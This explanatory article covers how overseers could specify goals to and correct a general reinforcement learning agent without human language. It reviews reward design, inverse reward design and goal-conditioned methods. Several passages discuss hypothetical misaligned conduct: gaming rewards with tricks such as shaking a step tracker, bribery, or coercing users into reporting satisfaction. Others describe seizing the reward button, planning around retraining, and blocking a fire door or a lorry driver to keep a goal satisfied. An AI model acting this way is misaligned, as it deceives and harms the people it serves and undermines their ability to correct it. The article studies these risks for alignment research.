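# Specifying goals to and correcting a general agent that has no human language

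## What is a general agent without human language, and what would overseers need to tell it?

A language-free agent is an artificial agent that learns by acting in real or simulated environments and observing the results, with no training on human text. Narrow programs of this kind have existed for decades and have learned board games, video games and the control of simulated robots. A general one would handle many tasks in many settings, including settings its makers never anticipated. The strongest general systems of 2026, by contrast, are built around a language model, a network that learned by predicting the next word across an enormous body of human writing. People direct these systems mostly by talking to them.

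The overseers of a language-free agent are the people who set its goals, watch it and correct it. They cannot explain to it what they want or ask it what it is doing, but they have other channels, meaning any way for information about what they want to reach the agent. They can reward it, show it pictures of a finished job, perform the job themselves while it records them, choose between two of its attempts, or step in to stop it. How much of what a person means these channels can convey is an open question, and the answer varies by channel.

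### Reinforcement learning in plain words

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep*, compares it to operant conditioning in psychology because the agent repeats actions that earned a reward and stops taking those that didn't.

For example, an agent in a simulated warehouse might control a robot with a camera and a lifting arm. Its overseers want it to bring crates to the loading dock, keep the fire door clear, and stop when someone switches on a red lamp. The agent's policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that maps its observations (the camera image) to its actions (drive, turn, lift, put down). The reward function is the rule that scores situations or actions during training. The simplest one here gives a point for each crate that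 reaches the dock and nothing for anything else. The agent also learns a value function, which estimates the future reward to expect from a given situation. With six crates on the shelves and plenty of time, the estimate should settle near six. If a shelf collapses and cuts off four crates, it should fall to about two.

In a common form of the method, the policy starts out close to random, so the robot wanders and only occasionally earns a point by landing a crate on the dock by luck. The learning algorithm compares each outcome with what the value function predicted. It makes actions slightly more probable if they led to a better outcome than predicted, and slightly less probable if they led to a worse one. It also adjusts the predictions. After many rounds, the robot fetches crates quickly. Nothing in this loop refers to the fire door or the lamp, and dumping a crate against the fire door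 lowers the agent's reward only if it slows down the next delivery.

AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol four games to one in 2016, had both of these parts as separate networks. The policy network selects the next move and the value network predicts the winner, according to DeepMind's description in ITPro's *‘A definitive preview of the AI era’*. Overseers of a Go program avoid most of the difficulty of specifying a goal. As Dean (2026) points out in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later*, Go has deterministic rules and a single reward at the end, win or lose. Winning is all that anyone wants from a Go program, and a few lines of code can check it, but no comparable check exists for whether a warehouse is run well.

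*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) gives the standard mathematical form of a general agent. The agent follows a policy π(a | h, g), which chooses each action a based on a task g and the history h of what the agent has seen and done. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected total of a task-specific reward, r_g, averaged over many environments and tasks. Zhu assumes that the task and its reward function are given, but notes that designing the reward is an important engineering problem in itself. A robot's reward, for example, might combine task success, time taken, energy used and safety. The assumption is reasonable in an introduction to learning methods, but for overseers of an agent without language, most of the problem is writing r_g and conveying g to a machine that cannot read.

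### Who is trying to build one

Two companies founded by leading figures in reinforcement learning have made this a practical question. David Silver, who worked on AlphaGo and its successors at DeepMind, now runs Ineffable Intelligence in London. On 27 April 2026 Muvija M reported for Reuters that the company had raised $1.1 billion at a $5.1 billion valuation in Europe's largest seed round, led by the venture firms Sequoia Capital and Lightspeed, with Nvidia and Google taking part. The state-owned British Business Bank put in $20 million. In June the company named Google Cloud as its infrastructure partner, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*. In September it took on six people with the title of cofounder. Four came from Google DeepMind, and three of those had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, which learned to play the video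 game StarCraft II. One of the three, Junhyuk Oh, will run reinforcement learning at the company, as Kahn reported.

Silver's stated goal, quoted in The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round to build superintelligence*, is an "endlessly learning superintelligence that self-discovers the foundations of all knowledge". He regards language models as fundamentally limited because they depend on human knowledge. Accounts differ on how strictly his own system will exclude human language. Huang and Lin, in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, give the strictest description, with no pre-training, no imitation, and no human data. Both are partners at Sequoia, which has invested in the company and has reason to make the bet sound bold. *UK backs company building breakthrough AI that can discover new knowledge*, a UK government press release about another investor's stake,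 contrasts the company's systems with ones trained "only" on existing data, which would leave room for some human text.

The investors' best evidence is AlphaGo Zero, the successor to AlphaGo, which learned Go without any human games. According to Huang and Lin, removing the human games and relying on self-play raised the program's Elo rating (the scale chess players use) from about 3,700 to over 5,000. So human data can be unnecessary, at least in a game with a perfect simulator and an undisputed reward. Both advantages shrink outside games. Zhu observes that real environments may not have accurate simulators or let an agent easily reset and try again, and that learning from scratch by trial and error may take too many resources to be practical.

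The other company is Oak Lab, which Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, started in July 2026 with his former student Khurram Javed. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents* reports that the long-term aim is an agent with a trillion parameters (adjustable numbers in its network) that learns and plans in real time on 20 watts of power. Sutton objects to the usual division between training and use. "All learning is continual," he says in Sequoia Capital's podcast episode *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. According to Sequoia's summary of the conversation, the founders want to build agents that learn from their own experience "rather than from us", and Sutton puts language models at roughly a quarter of intelligence. He sounded less certain in a lecture that The Tech (2026) covered in May, where he said of language models that "we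 just have to see" whether an opposing approach will eventually supersede them.

Oak Lab's plan would change the overseers' job in a way that Ineffable's publicity does not make clear. If the agent never stops learning, its policy is never final, and any correction has to survive whatever the agent learns later. Something also has to keep supplying the reward after the agent leaves the laboratory. The abstract of Sutton's talk *The Oak Architecture* describes an agent that constructs features of its world and then sets itself subtasks based on them. At any moment, such an agent might be working on a goal that no overseer set, though the subtasks are meant to serve the main reward in the end.

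Most of what the two companies have made public concerns their plans, funding and staff. That is enough reason to work out the oversight problem in advance, but it is weak evidence that a general agent without language will arrive soon or overtake systems that have language.

### Degrees of having no language

"Without human language" can mean several things, and the overseers' position differs with each.

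In the purest case, the agent has no language at all. Its sensors provide images and force readings. To the agent, the red lamp in the warehouse is like any other light until training links it to a consequence.

An agent might instead have a small vocabulary that it learned by acting. For example, a robot's overseers could display a symbol for "dock" and give a reward only if the robot then drives to the dock, and do the same for "crate", "left", "stop" and a few dozen more. Each of these becomes a grounded instruction, a word or sentence whose meaning the agent learned from what happens in its world. The overseers can then direct the robot from minute to minute, but each word means only what the robot learned in training. If "clear" always meant that there were no crates, the robot may treat an area with a parked trolley as clear, and the overseers can't explain the mistake with only a few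 dozen such words.

Or the agents might develop a language of their own. Two robots that share a narrow aisle could learn to exchange tones that prevent collisions, because robots that do so deliver more crates. Huang and Lin go much further and list language among the human inventions that Silver's system could rediscover and then surpass. This is an investor's hope, and no result supports it yet. Even if it came true, an agent could become much more capable without becoming any easier for overseers to talk to, because the signals would take their meaning from what the robots need to tell each other, and no body of shared writing would connect them with English. People could study the signals as a linguist studies an undocumented language, by noting which signals go with which events, but these speakers would have no particular reason to cooperate.

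An agent such as Google DeepMind's SIMA 2, which acts in video-game worlds but contains the Gemini language model, is not language-free in any of these senses.

### What training on text supplies

A model that has read human text shares many concepts with the people who instruct it. Zhu notes that such text contains extensive descriptions of events, actions and their consequences, even though next-word prediction was never designed to teach how the world behaves. A text-trained model has therefore read many times about fire doors, inspectors, blocked exits and people who failed to get out. The simulated warehouse never has a fire, and its fire door is a stretch of wall in a different colour that nobody opens, so the reason for keeping it clear lies outside the agent's experience. Training can teach the agent that blocking a certain patch of floor is penalised, but not why. The agent then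 has little basis for knowing what to keep clear in a second building where the door is green, or where a stack of pallets two metres away blocks the exit just as effectively.

Text also conveys what people usually mind. Someone who asks a new colleague to move some crates does not also tell him not to crush the contents, ram the shelving or run over anyone's foot. A model trained on text has learned a great many such expectations. It may describe them accurately and still not act on them, but its overseers only need to point it to what it has already learned. The overseers of a language-free agent have to think of each expectation and then teach it through rewards, examples or interventions.

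Overseers can also question a text-trained model. Before the work starts, they can ask whether it takes the rule about the door to cover pallets, and afterwards they can ask why it left a crate in the aisle. The answers may be mistaken or even untruthful, but the overseers can check them against the behaviour. With a language-free agent, they have only the behaviour and whatever they can make out inside the network. Behaviour can be hard to read even for experts. When AlphaGo played its 37th move in the second game against Lee, the commentators almost unanimously said that no human would play it, and engineers had to look into the program to estimate the chance of a human choosing it at 1 in 10,000, as Dean recounts. Lee thought for more than twelve minutes before he replied, and he lost the game. Overseers who see an agent take a strange detour through a warehouse have no final score, as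 there is in Go, to settle whether the choice was a good one.

### What has to get across, and by what means

What the overseers need to convey falls into three parts, and they behave differently.

An intention is what the overseers want the agent to bring about, such as crates on the dock. It includes much that they would never state, for example that these should be the crates on today's order and that people should still be able to walk across the dock afterwards. A constraint must hold throughout the task. If the fire door has to be clear at every moment, a robot that blocks it for ten minutes has broken the rule even if it tidies up afterwards. A correction is meant to change what the agent is already doing. The red lamp is the simplest example, but it is ambiguous. It might mean "halt for a moment, someone is crossing", "that was the wrong crate", or "never take that route again". A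 person would look round to see which. The agent needs some way to tell whether it should only pause or also learn something from the signal, and it needs to treat the signal as information about what the overseers want rather than as an obstacle to reaching the next crate.

For all of this the overseers have the following channels:

- Reward. They write a function that scores what happens, or hand out the scores themselves. Silver and Sutton have proposed a reward that adapts to people's feedback.
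- Goals as states or images. They show the agent a picture of the dock with six crates on it. This requires a goal-conditioned policy, one that takes a goal as a second input and acts to reach it.
- Demonstrations. Someone drives the robot through the job, and the agent learns from the recording.
- Preference comparisons. An overseer watches two runs and picks the better one. Many such judgements can train a reward model, a network that predicts the reward people would give.
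- Interventions. Someone switches on the lamp, takes over the controls, carries a crate back to its shelf, or retrains the agent.
- Grounded instructions, if the agent has learned a vocabulary.

These channels do not correspond one-to-one with intentions, constraints and corrections. Suppose an overseer deducts a point when the robot sets a crate down by the fire door. She may mean that it must never do this, that this is undesirable but sometimes justified, or that it was wrong this time because an inspector was due. The learning algorithm receives the same minus one in each case and, unlike a colleague, cannot ask her which she meant.

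## How much of an intention can a reward function carry?

In 2004, Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that anything people mean by a goal or purpose can be thought of as maximising the expected total of a single number received over time. If he is right, the warehouse robot's overseers could in principle convey everything they want through rewards alone, though they would still have to find the right numbers.

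### When a reward can express a goal

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) worked out the conditions a goal must meet for the hypothesis to hold. They treat a goal as a set of preferences over histories, which are the sequences of observations and actions in a run. Chance affects most runs, so the preferences must also cover gambles, such as a 90% chance of one history and a 10% chance of another. A suitable reward function exists if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms. The first four are von Neumann and Morgenstern's standard axioms of rational choice, and the fifth is new.

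- Completeness: for any two gambles, the overseers prefer one or are indifferent. They can't decline to compare them.
- Transitivity: if they prefer A to B and B to C, they prefer A to C.
- Independence: if they prefer A to B, they also prefer a coin flip between A and C to the same coin flip between B and C.
- Continuity: if they rank A above B and B above C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
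- Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the difference in value between them by a factor γ between 0 and 1. The factor can depend on the step but not on what follows it.

When all five hold, the value u of a history obeys a simple rule:

u(t · h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h)

Here t is the first step, h is the rest of the history, r(t) is the reward for that step, and γ(t) is the discount on everything afterwards. This is a Markov reward, meaning it depends only on the most recent step. If the preferences satisfy the first four axioms but not the fifth, a numerical reward still exists, but it may depend on everything that has happened so far. The agent and the overseers may both be unable to keep track of that much.

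The axioms exclude some preferences that overseers may well have. Suppose an overseer prefers delivering ten crates to delivering nine, and prefers either to an injured colleague. Continuity then implies that some sufficiently small chance of injury is worth taking for the tenth crate. No reward function matches the preferences of an overseer who refuses every such trade. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) similarly argues that, because of the completeness axiom, anyone who accepts the hypothesis gives up goals that contain incomparable or incommensurable values.

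Limits on averages can break independence, as Bowling and colleagues show with a small constructed example. In a warehouse version, an agent must deliver as many crates as possible while blocking the fire door for at most five minutes a day on average. Plan A delivers six crates and never blocks the door. Plan B delivers ten and blocks it for eight minutes, so the overseers have to choose A. But a daily coin flip between the two plans averages eight crates and four minutes, which is within the limit and better than A. This violates independence, which requires that mixing a worse plan into a better one never improves it.

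The theorem also covers the case where the preferences belong to a designer who observes more than the agent does. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) accepts that the theorem settles the hypothesis on its own terms. Bowling and colleagues give an efficient algorithm for building the reward from the preferences, but in practice somebody must first supply preferences over every history that might matter, and the overseers of a general agent can't list those histories.

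### A task that no reward on current states can express

Some very simple tasks fail the fifth axiom. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) describe an agent moving on a grid. The agent's state is just its coordinates, and its task is to always move in the same direction, which can be any of the four. No Markov reward scores all four of these policies above every other policy.

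*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) contains a short proof. Suppose that "always north" and "always east" both earn the highest possible total. Then north and east are both best moves in every square. A policy that goes north from one square and east from the next therefore makes a best move every time, so it also earns the highest total. But this policy zigzags, which the task forbids.

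Whether a move is right can depend on earlier moves, which the robot's coordinates don't record. In the warehouse, for example, a traffic rule might let a robot circle the aisles in either direction as long as it doesn't switch during a shift. A reward based on the robot's position and next move can't express this rule unless the state also includes the direction in which the robot set out. The overseers have to foresee the need to add such a record to the state for each rule that depends on the past.

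Abel and colleagues also estimated how common such tasks are. They drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting they tested, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no matching reward. The share with a matching reward fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Random tasks in tiny environments are a poor guide to how often the tasks people want done have no matching reward.

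Another of their results matters more for a general agent. They prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments even when no single reward suits all of them. So an overseer who knows exactly what she wants may still be unable to write the reward if she doesn't know which environment the agent will work in.

### What the warehouse reward leaves out

The fire door is a more ordinary problem, since a reward that protects it does exist, but the overseers didn't write it. With one point per crate, a policy that delivers ten crates scores ten whether it keeps the door clear or leaves a stack of pallets against it. This reward gives training no basis for favouring the clear door, and if the stack saves enough time for an eleventh crate, training will favour the blocked one. Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025), in *Goals vs. Rewards*, call a specification underspecified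 if behaviour other than the intended behaviour can also be optimal under it.

The overseers could add a penalty for blocking the door, but they would have to choose its size. At a tenth of a point per second, blocking the door for five seconds is worthwhile whenever it gains a crate. At a thousand points per second, the robot may refuse to carry anything past the door. Most people have not worked out how many crates a blocked exit is worth. Abel and colleagues cite earlier researchers who made the same complaint about having to put a number on a scuffed wall.

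### Treating the written reward as evidence

If overseers will always leave things out, the agent could allow for that when it interprets what they wrote. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes an agent that treats the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants, given the environment she had in mind when she wrote it. The paper's main example involves an engineer called Alice and a robot that encounters lava.

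1. Alice wants the robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She pictures a world of dirt, grass and targets, and writes a reward that produces good routes there. Lava never occurs to her.
2. After deployment, the robot comes to a patch of lava that lies across the shortest route. The written reward contains no penalty for lava, so a robot that takes it literally drives in.
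3. A robot using inverse reward design considers which true rewards could have led Alice to write this one. A reward that punishes lava produces the same routes on a lava-free map as a reward that ignores it. What Alice wrote therefore can't tell the robot which of them she meant.
4. Grass is different, because it was on the map. Changing its weight would have changed the routes, so the written reward is real evidence of how Alice feels about grass.
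5. The robot samples several rewards that fit the evidence and plans for the worst case among them. Under at least one of them lava is very costly, so the robot goes round.

The inference rests on a single assumption, that a designer is more likely to write a reward if it leads to behaviour she would truly value in the training environment:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × expected true reward of the resulting behaviour)

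The number β represents how good the designer is at writing rewards. Applying Bayes' rule to this model of the designer gives a probability for each possible true reward.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on simulated grids. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps contained 5% lava. In the easier tests, the robot had a ready-made indicator for each terrain, including lava. In the harder ones, it received only 50 raw numbers per square, and the designer's reward came from samples of dirt, grass and target. The robot that used inverse reward design entered lava less often than the one that took its reward literally. Both did worse when the reward depended on a classifier that had to label every square as dirt, grass or target. The literal robot did worse because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as target. Inference was harder for the robot using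 inverse reward design because it had to find rewards on the raw numbers that would explain routes planned from the classifier's labels.

None of this requires words, which makes it attractive for an agent without language. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare it to the way a listener who hears "some of the apples are red" concludes that not all are, since the speaker would otherwise have said so. The agent applies similar reasoning to a list of numbers, but it needs a good deal of background knowledge. According to *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), the method assumes that the agent knows the training environment, the rewards the designer could have written, and the behaviour each would produce. The true reward, or something close to it, also has to be among the candidates the agent considers.

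Planning for the worst case can also make an agent avoid things its designer would want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as readily as lava. That is tolerable on a small grid, but a general agent comes across unfamiliar things all the time and would get little done if it avoided them all. The researchers expected that the robot would eventually need to ask its designer questions. An agent without language would have to ask in another way, for example by showing her two routes and letting her choose.

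How well the method protects the fire door depends on the training building. If the door was in a corner that no sensible route came near, the robot has no evidence about it and will be careful, as with the lava. But if the fastest way to deliver crates in training already involved stacking pallets against the door, the method would count the blocked door as a sign that Alice doesn't mind, even if she never noticed it. This is because the method assumes that she chose a reward whose results she liked.

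### How well people write rewards

How much repair a reward needs depends on how well people wrote it. Rani and colleagues compared rewards with goals in a study of 30 participants recruited online, 21 of whom had never taken an AI course. Half of them watched videos of a machine doing a job and then tried to specify that job. The three jobs were a robot moving a suitcase, a robot arm stacking blocks, and a self-driving car picking up a passenger and charging its battery. Each participant specified every job once as a goal, by choosing facts that should be true at the end, and once as a reward, by filling in a grid of scores. The researchers then computed what an optimal agent would do with each reward and compared the result with the video.

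They expected goals to be easier to get right, but only 18% of the goals were correct, compared with 47% of the rewards. About a fifth of those correct rewards also allowed other behaviour. People's goals often included facts that were true only partway through the job, such as "the robot is holding the suitcase" when the robot had put it down by the end. When five new participants watched videos that highlighted which facts stopped being true, 73% of their goals and 67% of their rewards were correct. In another variant, 15 people scored facts alone instead of combinations of facts and actions, and 67% of their goals and 67% of their rewards were correct.

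Specifying rewards took more effort than specifying goals. Participants rated the workload at 12.7 for rewards and 9.4 for goals on a scale from 0 to 20, and rewards took them about 1.8 times as long. Most found goals easier to specify. The other half of the participants picked which of three videos matched a given specification, and were right more than 90% of the time with both goals and rewards.

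So people with little training can write workable rewards for small jobs, though they often fail. The jobs were also much easier than anything the overseers of a general agent would face. Nothing happened by chance, and each job involved only six or seven facts, all listed for the participants. Their most common fault was specifying too much, but the overseers of the warehouse robot would more likely specify too little, because they have no list to remind them of things like fire doors.

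Rani and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Booth and others, *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, as showing that even rewards written by reinforcement learning experts contain oversights and inaccuracies. Engineers usually write a reward, watch what the agent does and adjust the reward, which works for faults they notice while they are still watching.

### A reward that adapts to feedback

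Silver and Sutton, in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, a 2025 preprint, propose making that adjustment part of the system. They object to rewarding an action based on an expert's opinion of it before anyone has seen its results, because the agent then can't discover strategies that the expert fails to appreciate. They want what they call grounded rewards, which come from measurable consequences. A science agent looking for a stronger material could be rewarded for measured tensile strength. People can supply grounded rewards too, by reporting whether a cake tasted good after eating it.

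No single measurement would let people direct a general agent to whatever they want, so Silver and Sutton suggest using a neural network to produce the reward. The network takes in the agent's interactions with the user and the environment, selects or combines measured signals according to the user's goal, and outputs one number. For "improve my fitness", the number might depend on heart rate, hours of sleep and steps walked. For "help me learn Spanish", it might be the user's exam results. This number is the agent's immediate target, but the user also reports how satisfied she is, and her reports are used to correct the network over time. Silver and Sutton hope that a small amount of human feedback could guide a large amount of independent learning this way.

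Both of their example goals are in English. Interpreting them requires knowing that fitness has to do with heart rate and that an exam measures Spanish, and an agent that has never read human text lacks that knowledge. A text-trained model inside the reward network could supply it, but then the system as a whole would no longer be free of human language. Alternatively, the overseers could choose the signals themselves and use feedback only to set the weights. In the warehouse, the signals might be the crate count, the number of collisions and a pressure sensor in front of the fire door, with a button for the overseers to show approval. This needs no words, but it works only if somebody thought to install the pressure sensor.

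Steven Byrnes, who studies how to give reinforcement learning agents safe motivations, thinks the proposal fails even if the system understands the goal. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), he first checks the example goals for specification gaming, meaning ways to score highly that the reward's designer did not intend. An agent rewarded for the user's step count could fasten her tracker to a paint shaker, and one rewarded for exam results could bribe the examiner. Adding user feedback gives the agent another number to raise, and a sufficiently capable agent could raise it by forcing the user to report satisfaction.

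He then considers the two-level design, which he takes to mean something like a pair of buttons marked "good" and "bad" that tune the weights on a hundred measured signals. He admits he may have misread a vague description. If he has it right, the buttons select from a space of possible rewards that he calls a "100-dimensional snake pit". He argues that every reward in that space would lead a powerful agent to do dangerous things, so a better way of choosing among them wouldn't help.

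Byrnes quotes Silver's answer to this kind of worry from a DeepMind podcast. Silver said that an agent whose overall goal was human well-being would notice people's distress if it began covering the world in paperclips, and would change its combination of signals. He added that he didn't claim to have the answers and that much research remained. Byrnes replies that distress signals are also measurements, and an agent can reduce them by changing the people who send them.

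One reader of the essay thought ordinary human feedback would handle Byrnes's examples, because an agent still forming its values would be too weak to coerce anyone. Its clumsy attempts would earn disapproval, and it would learn not to try. This reader worried more about goal misgeneralisation, in which the agent learns a goal that matches the intended one only in training. Byrnes answered that a powerful learner keeps exploring. A chess program that learns early that losing its queen is bad can still discover a good queen sacrifice later. Another reader suggested that Silver could treat the sketch as a starting point and improve it before agents became dangerous. Byrnes doubts that developers can count on this, partly because he expects a capable agent to plan around attempts to retrain it, and partly because nobody yet knows whether the problem has a solution, though he guesses it does.

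Neither side had experiments on the kind of agent they were discussing, which doesn't exist yet. Byrnes's examples are convincing about what a reward would permit, but less convincing about whether training would produce an agent that pursued the reward in those ways. He agrees that, for weaker agents, noticing faults and changing the reward works well.

A third reader argued that developers would have to solve specification gaming anyway, since an agent that games its reward is useless. Byrnes disagreed. He argued that overseers could press a reward button only once they were sure that a job had gone well, for instance after the money had reached their bank account and they had checked where it came from. He expects this to produce useful work until the agent is able to seize the button. The method needs no formula or shared language, so it could work for a language-free agent, but it rewards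 only what the overseers know how to check. He wouldn't rely on it for AI safety research, where a persuasive wrong answer could get the button pressed just as a right one would. In the warehouse, an overseer who checks only the number of crates would press the button even if the fire door was blocked.

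## Can a goal be given directly, as a state, an image or a logical condition?

A reward function usually describes one job. If the overseers want crates at the packing bench instead of the dock, they have to write another reward and train the robot again. They would save a lot of work by training the robot once to bring about many different situations, then showing it the one they want.

### One policy for many goals

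A goal-conditioned policy, written π(a | s, g), gives the probability of each action a when the agent is in state s and has goal g. It is a special case of the general policy π(a | h, g) described earlier. Zhu notes that the current state can replace the history h if the agent knows the environment and observes it fully. Because the goal is an input, an overseer can switch from "crate at the dock" to "crate at the bench" halfway through a run, and the robot acts on the new goal at its next step.

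Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Hindsight Experience Replay*, treat a goal as a yes-or-no test on the state. The test can demand one exact state, or it can look at only part of the state. In their experiments with a robot arm, the test checked whether a box was close enough to a target point and ignored the position of the arm. Each goal g then has its own reward r_g, which depends on whether the state passes the test, and the value function takes the goal as an input too:

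V(s, g) = expected total of γᵗ r_g(sₜ), starting from s and acting to reach g

Here t is the step number and γ is again the discount. When a robot is holding a crate at shelf B, V is highest for the goal "crate at shelf B" and lower for "crate at the dock".

### Turning failed runs into successes

A yes-or-no reward is easy to write but hard to learn from, because an untrained agent almost never earns it. Andrychowicz and colleagues illustrate this with a row of on-off switches that the agent must match to a target pattern by flipping one switch at a time. A standard algorithm learned to do this with up to 13 switches, but failed on longer rows because it practically never reached the target by chance.

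The researchers tried an obvious fix, which was to reward progress, for example by increasing the reward as the box got closer to the target. They tested several rewards of this kind, and none worked on any of the three tasks: pushing a box, sliding a puck, and lifting a box to a point in the air. In some runs the arm learned to leave the box alone, because pushing it the wrong way reduced the reward.

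Hindsight relabelling helps an agent learn more from its failures. Suppose a warehouse robot has to take a crate to the dock, but makes a wrong turn and ends up at shelf B.

1. The robot stores the run with its original goal, "crate at the dock". Under that goal the run is a failure.
2. It stores a second copy with the goal changed to "crate at shelf B" and recalculates the reward. This copy is a success.
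3. It trains on both copies, and so learns something about getting to shelf B from a run that failed to reach the dock.

The relabelled copy is accurate because the goal affects only which movements the robot makes, and the same movements would have led to shelf B whatever the goal. With relabelling, the algorithm handled rows of 50 switches and solved all three arm tasks almost perfectly. Without it, the arm solved none. The researchers then moved the lifting policy from simulation to a real arm, where it succeeded in two of five trials. After they retrained it with small random errors added to its observations, it succeeded in all five.

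Relabelling teaches the robot only about places it has already reached. According to *Generalized Back-Stepping Experience Replay in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2024), the chance that random exploration reaches a goal shrinks exponentially with the goal's distance, so for distant goals the agent collects only failures. Relabelling is also a problem for the overseers, because a relabelled run is scored by the situation the robot reached. If the robot left pallets against the fire door on its way to shelf B, the run still counts as a complete success.

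### Learning what is likely to come later

Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to learn the value function without computing any rewards. Take one moment from a recorded run, when the robot is at the top of an aisle and turns left. Pair it with a situation from later in the same run, say the robot at the dock, and with a situation from some other run, say the robot at the charging bay. A network learns to tell the true continuation from the random one. After many such comparisons, its score approaches

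f(s, a, g) = log [ p(g comes later | s, a) / p(g) ]

The numerator is the probability of reaching g after taking action a in state s, with earlier arrivals counting for more. The denominator, p(g), is how common g is across all the recorded data. Since p(g) is the same for every action, the policy only has to favour the action with the highest score for its goal. Nobody has to write a reward or decide how to measure distance to the goal.

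*1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* (Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) showed that this method works much better with deeper networks. Reinforcement learning networks of this kind usually have about four layers. With up to 64 layers, the agents spent two to five times as long near their goals in robot-arm tasks, over 20 times as long in large mazes, and over 50 times as long in tasks with a simulated human body. Only the networks that score actions had a thousand layers, and only in the hardest maze tasks. The policy network stayed at 512 layers because its training became unstable.

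Performance often jumped at particular network depths, and the behaviour changed too. With four layers, the simulated body fell over or threw itself towards the target, but with 16 it walked. In a maze with a wall in the way, a 64-layer agent collapsed, while a 256-layer agent vaulted over the wall or crossed it in a sitting position.

Deeper networks also did better on goals beyond their training. In one experiment, a simulated four-legged robot was trained only on goals up to three units from its starting point, then tested on goals up to six units away, round a wall. The four-layer network reached only the nearest of the test goals. The 64-layer network sometimes reached the furthest, apparently by joining short trips it had already learned. But extra depth made little difference when agents learned from a fixed set of recordings instead of exploring for themselves.

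The vault is a remarkable result for an agent without rewards or demonstrations. It is also consistent with the goal, which specified a position on the other side of the wall and included no information about the wall itself. In a warehouse, the wall might be a barrier that keeps robots out of a walkway. A clumsy robot stays behind the barrier because it can't get over it, so its overseers may never notice that they left this requirement out of the goal.

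### A photograph as the goal

In the experiments so far, the goal was mostly a list of coordinates. An overseer would find it easier to provide a photograph. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) shows that real robot arms can act on a goal given this way.

Their system learned in two stages. First, a network learned from over a million hours of internet video to predict a compressed summary of each missing part, rather than its pixels. This stage used no text, but a great many of the videos showed people doing things, so the system still learned from human examples. In the second stage, another network learned from less than 62 hours of robot-arm video how the summary changes when the arm makes a particular movement.

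The system predicts the results of possible movements and looks for those that should bring its camera view closest to the goal photograph. It then makes a move and plans again. Robot arms in two laboratories picked up and placed unfamiliar objects this way, although the system had no training data from either laboratory and no reward for the task. The researchers supplied sub-goals, so the system didn't have to plan the whole task from a single photograph of the end result.

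A photograph of a goal includes irrelevant details and doesn't mark which ones matter. Suppose the overseers give the warehouse robot a picture of the dock with six crates on it. The picture also shows the order of the crates, the afternoon light, a half-open roller door, and a jacket on a hook. A robot that tried to match every detail would put the crates in the same order, look for a jacket, and wait for the afternoon.

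The summaries in V-JEPA 2 reduce this problem because they mostly represent the predictable parts of a scene and leave out details such as the exact position of each leaf on a tree. But training on video, rather than the overseers, determines which differences matter, so the summary could leave out a puddle of oil on the dock. The overseers could take several photographs with different light and crate orders to show which details may vary, but they would have to think of the variations themselves.

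The photograph also leaves out most of what the overseers meant. The fire door is probably outside the frame. Even if the photograph shows the door unobstructed, it covers only one moment, and a picture of a final scene cannot express "never", "before" or "keep doing".

The photograph also doesn't show what should happen after the goal is reached. Eysenbach and colleagues describe their objective as, in effect, going to the goal and staying there. A robot with that objective does best if the dock keeps looking like the photograph, so it gains by stopping a lorry driver from taking the first crate, even though the overseers wanted the crates on the dock so that someone could take them away.

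### Conditions built from objects and relations

Photographs are no use as goals if the agent never sees the same scene twice. Craftax, the survival game used by Matthews, Jackson and colleagues (2026) in *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once*, generates a new world for each attempt, so they gave their agents conditions instead, such as carrying exactly five pieces of wood or standing next to a furnace. Many scenes can satisfy one condition, and one scene can satisfy several. The same is true of most jobs that people want done.

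The researchers listed 512 conditions as goals and built a network that estimates the value of every action for all of them at once. The agent therefore learns about all 512 goals from each step of experience. This ran 264 times faster than relabelling every run with every goal, and only about a third slower than learning about one goal at a time. The network did poorly on some easy goals because it has to divide its capacity among all 512, so they also trained an ordinary goal-conditioned network that learns with its help.

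Success after a billion steps varied widely between goals. One version of the combined system could always collect a piece of wood on request, and it collected nine pieces 90% of the time. It obtained one piece of coal in 57% of attempts, three pieces in 7%, and one piece of iron in 1%. It could always stand next to a plant but never managed to stand next to a ripe one. It produced exactly two arrows 81% of the time and exactly one arrow 1% of the time, presumably because the game makes arrows in pairs. An overseer therefore can't assume that an agent that achieves one goal will achieve a similar one.

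The method also needs a finite list of conditions before training starts. If the overseers realize a month later that they should have included "fire door clear", they cannot ask for it.

*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes DeepMind's XLand, which avoids a fixed list of goals by building them from parts. Its simulated three-dimensional worlds contain up to three players and movable objects in three colours and four shapes. Goals use a handful of relations (near, on, seeing, holding) and their opposites, joined by "and" and "or". One goal might be to hold a purple sphere while near a yellow sphere, or to be near the yellow sphere while seeing an opponent who isn't holding it. The agent receives the goal as an input along with its view of the world, and earns one point on each step that the goal is true.

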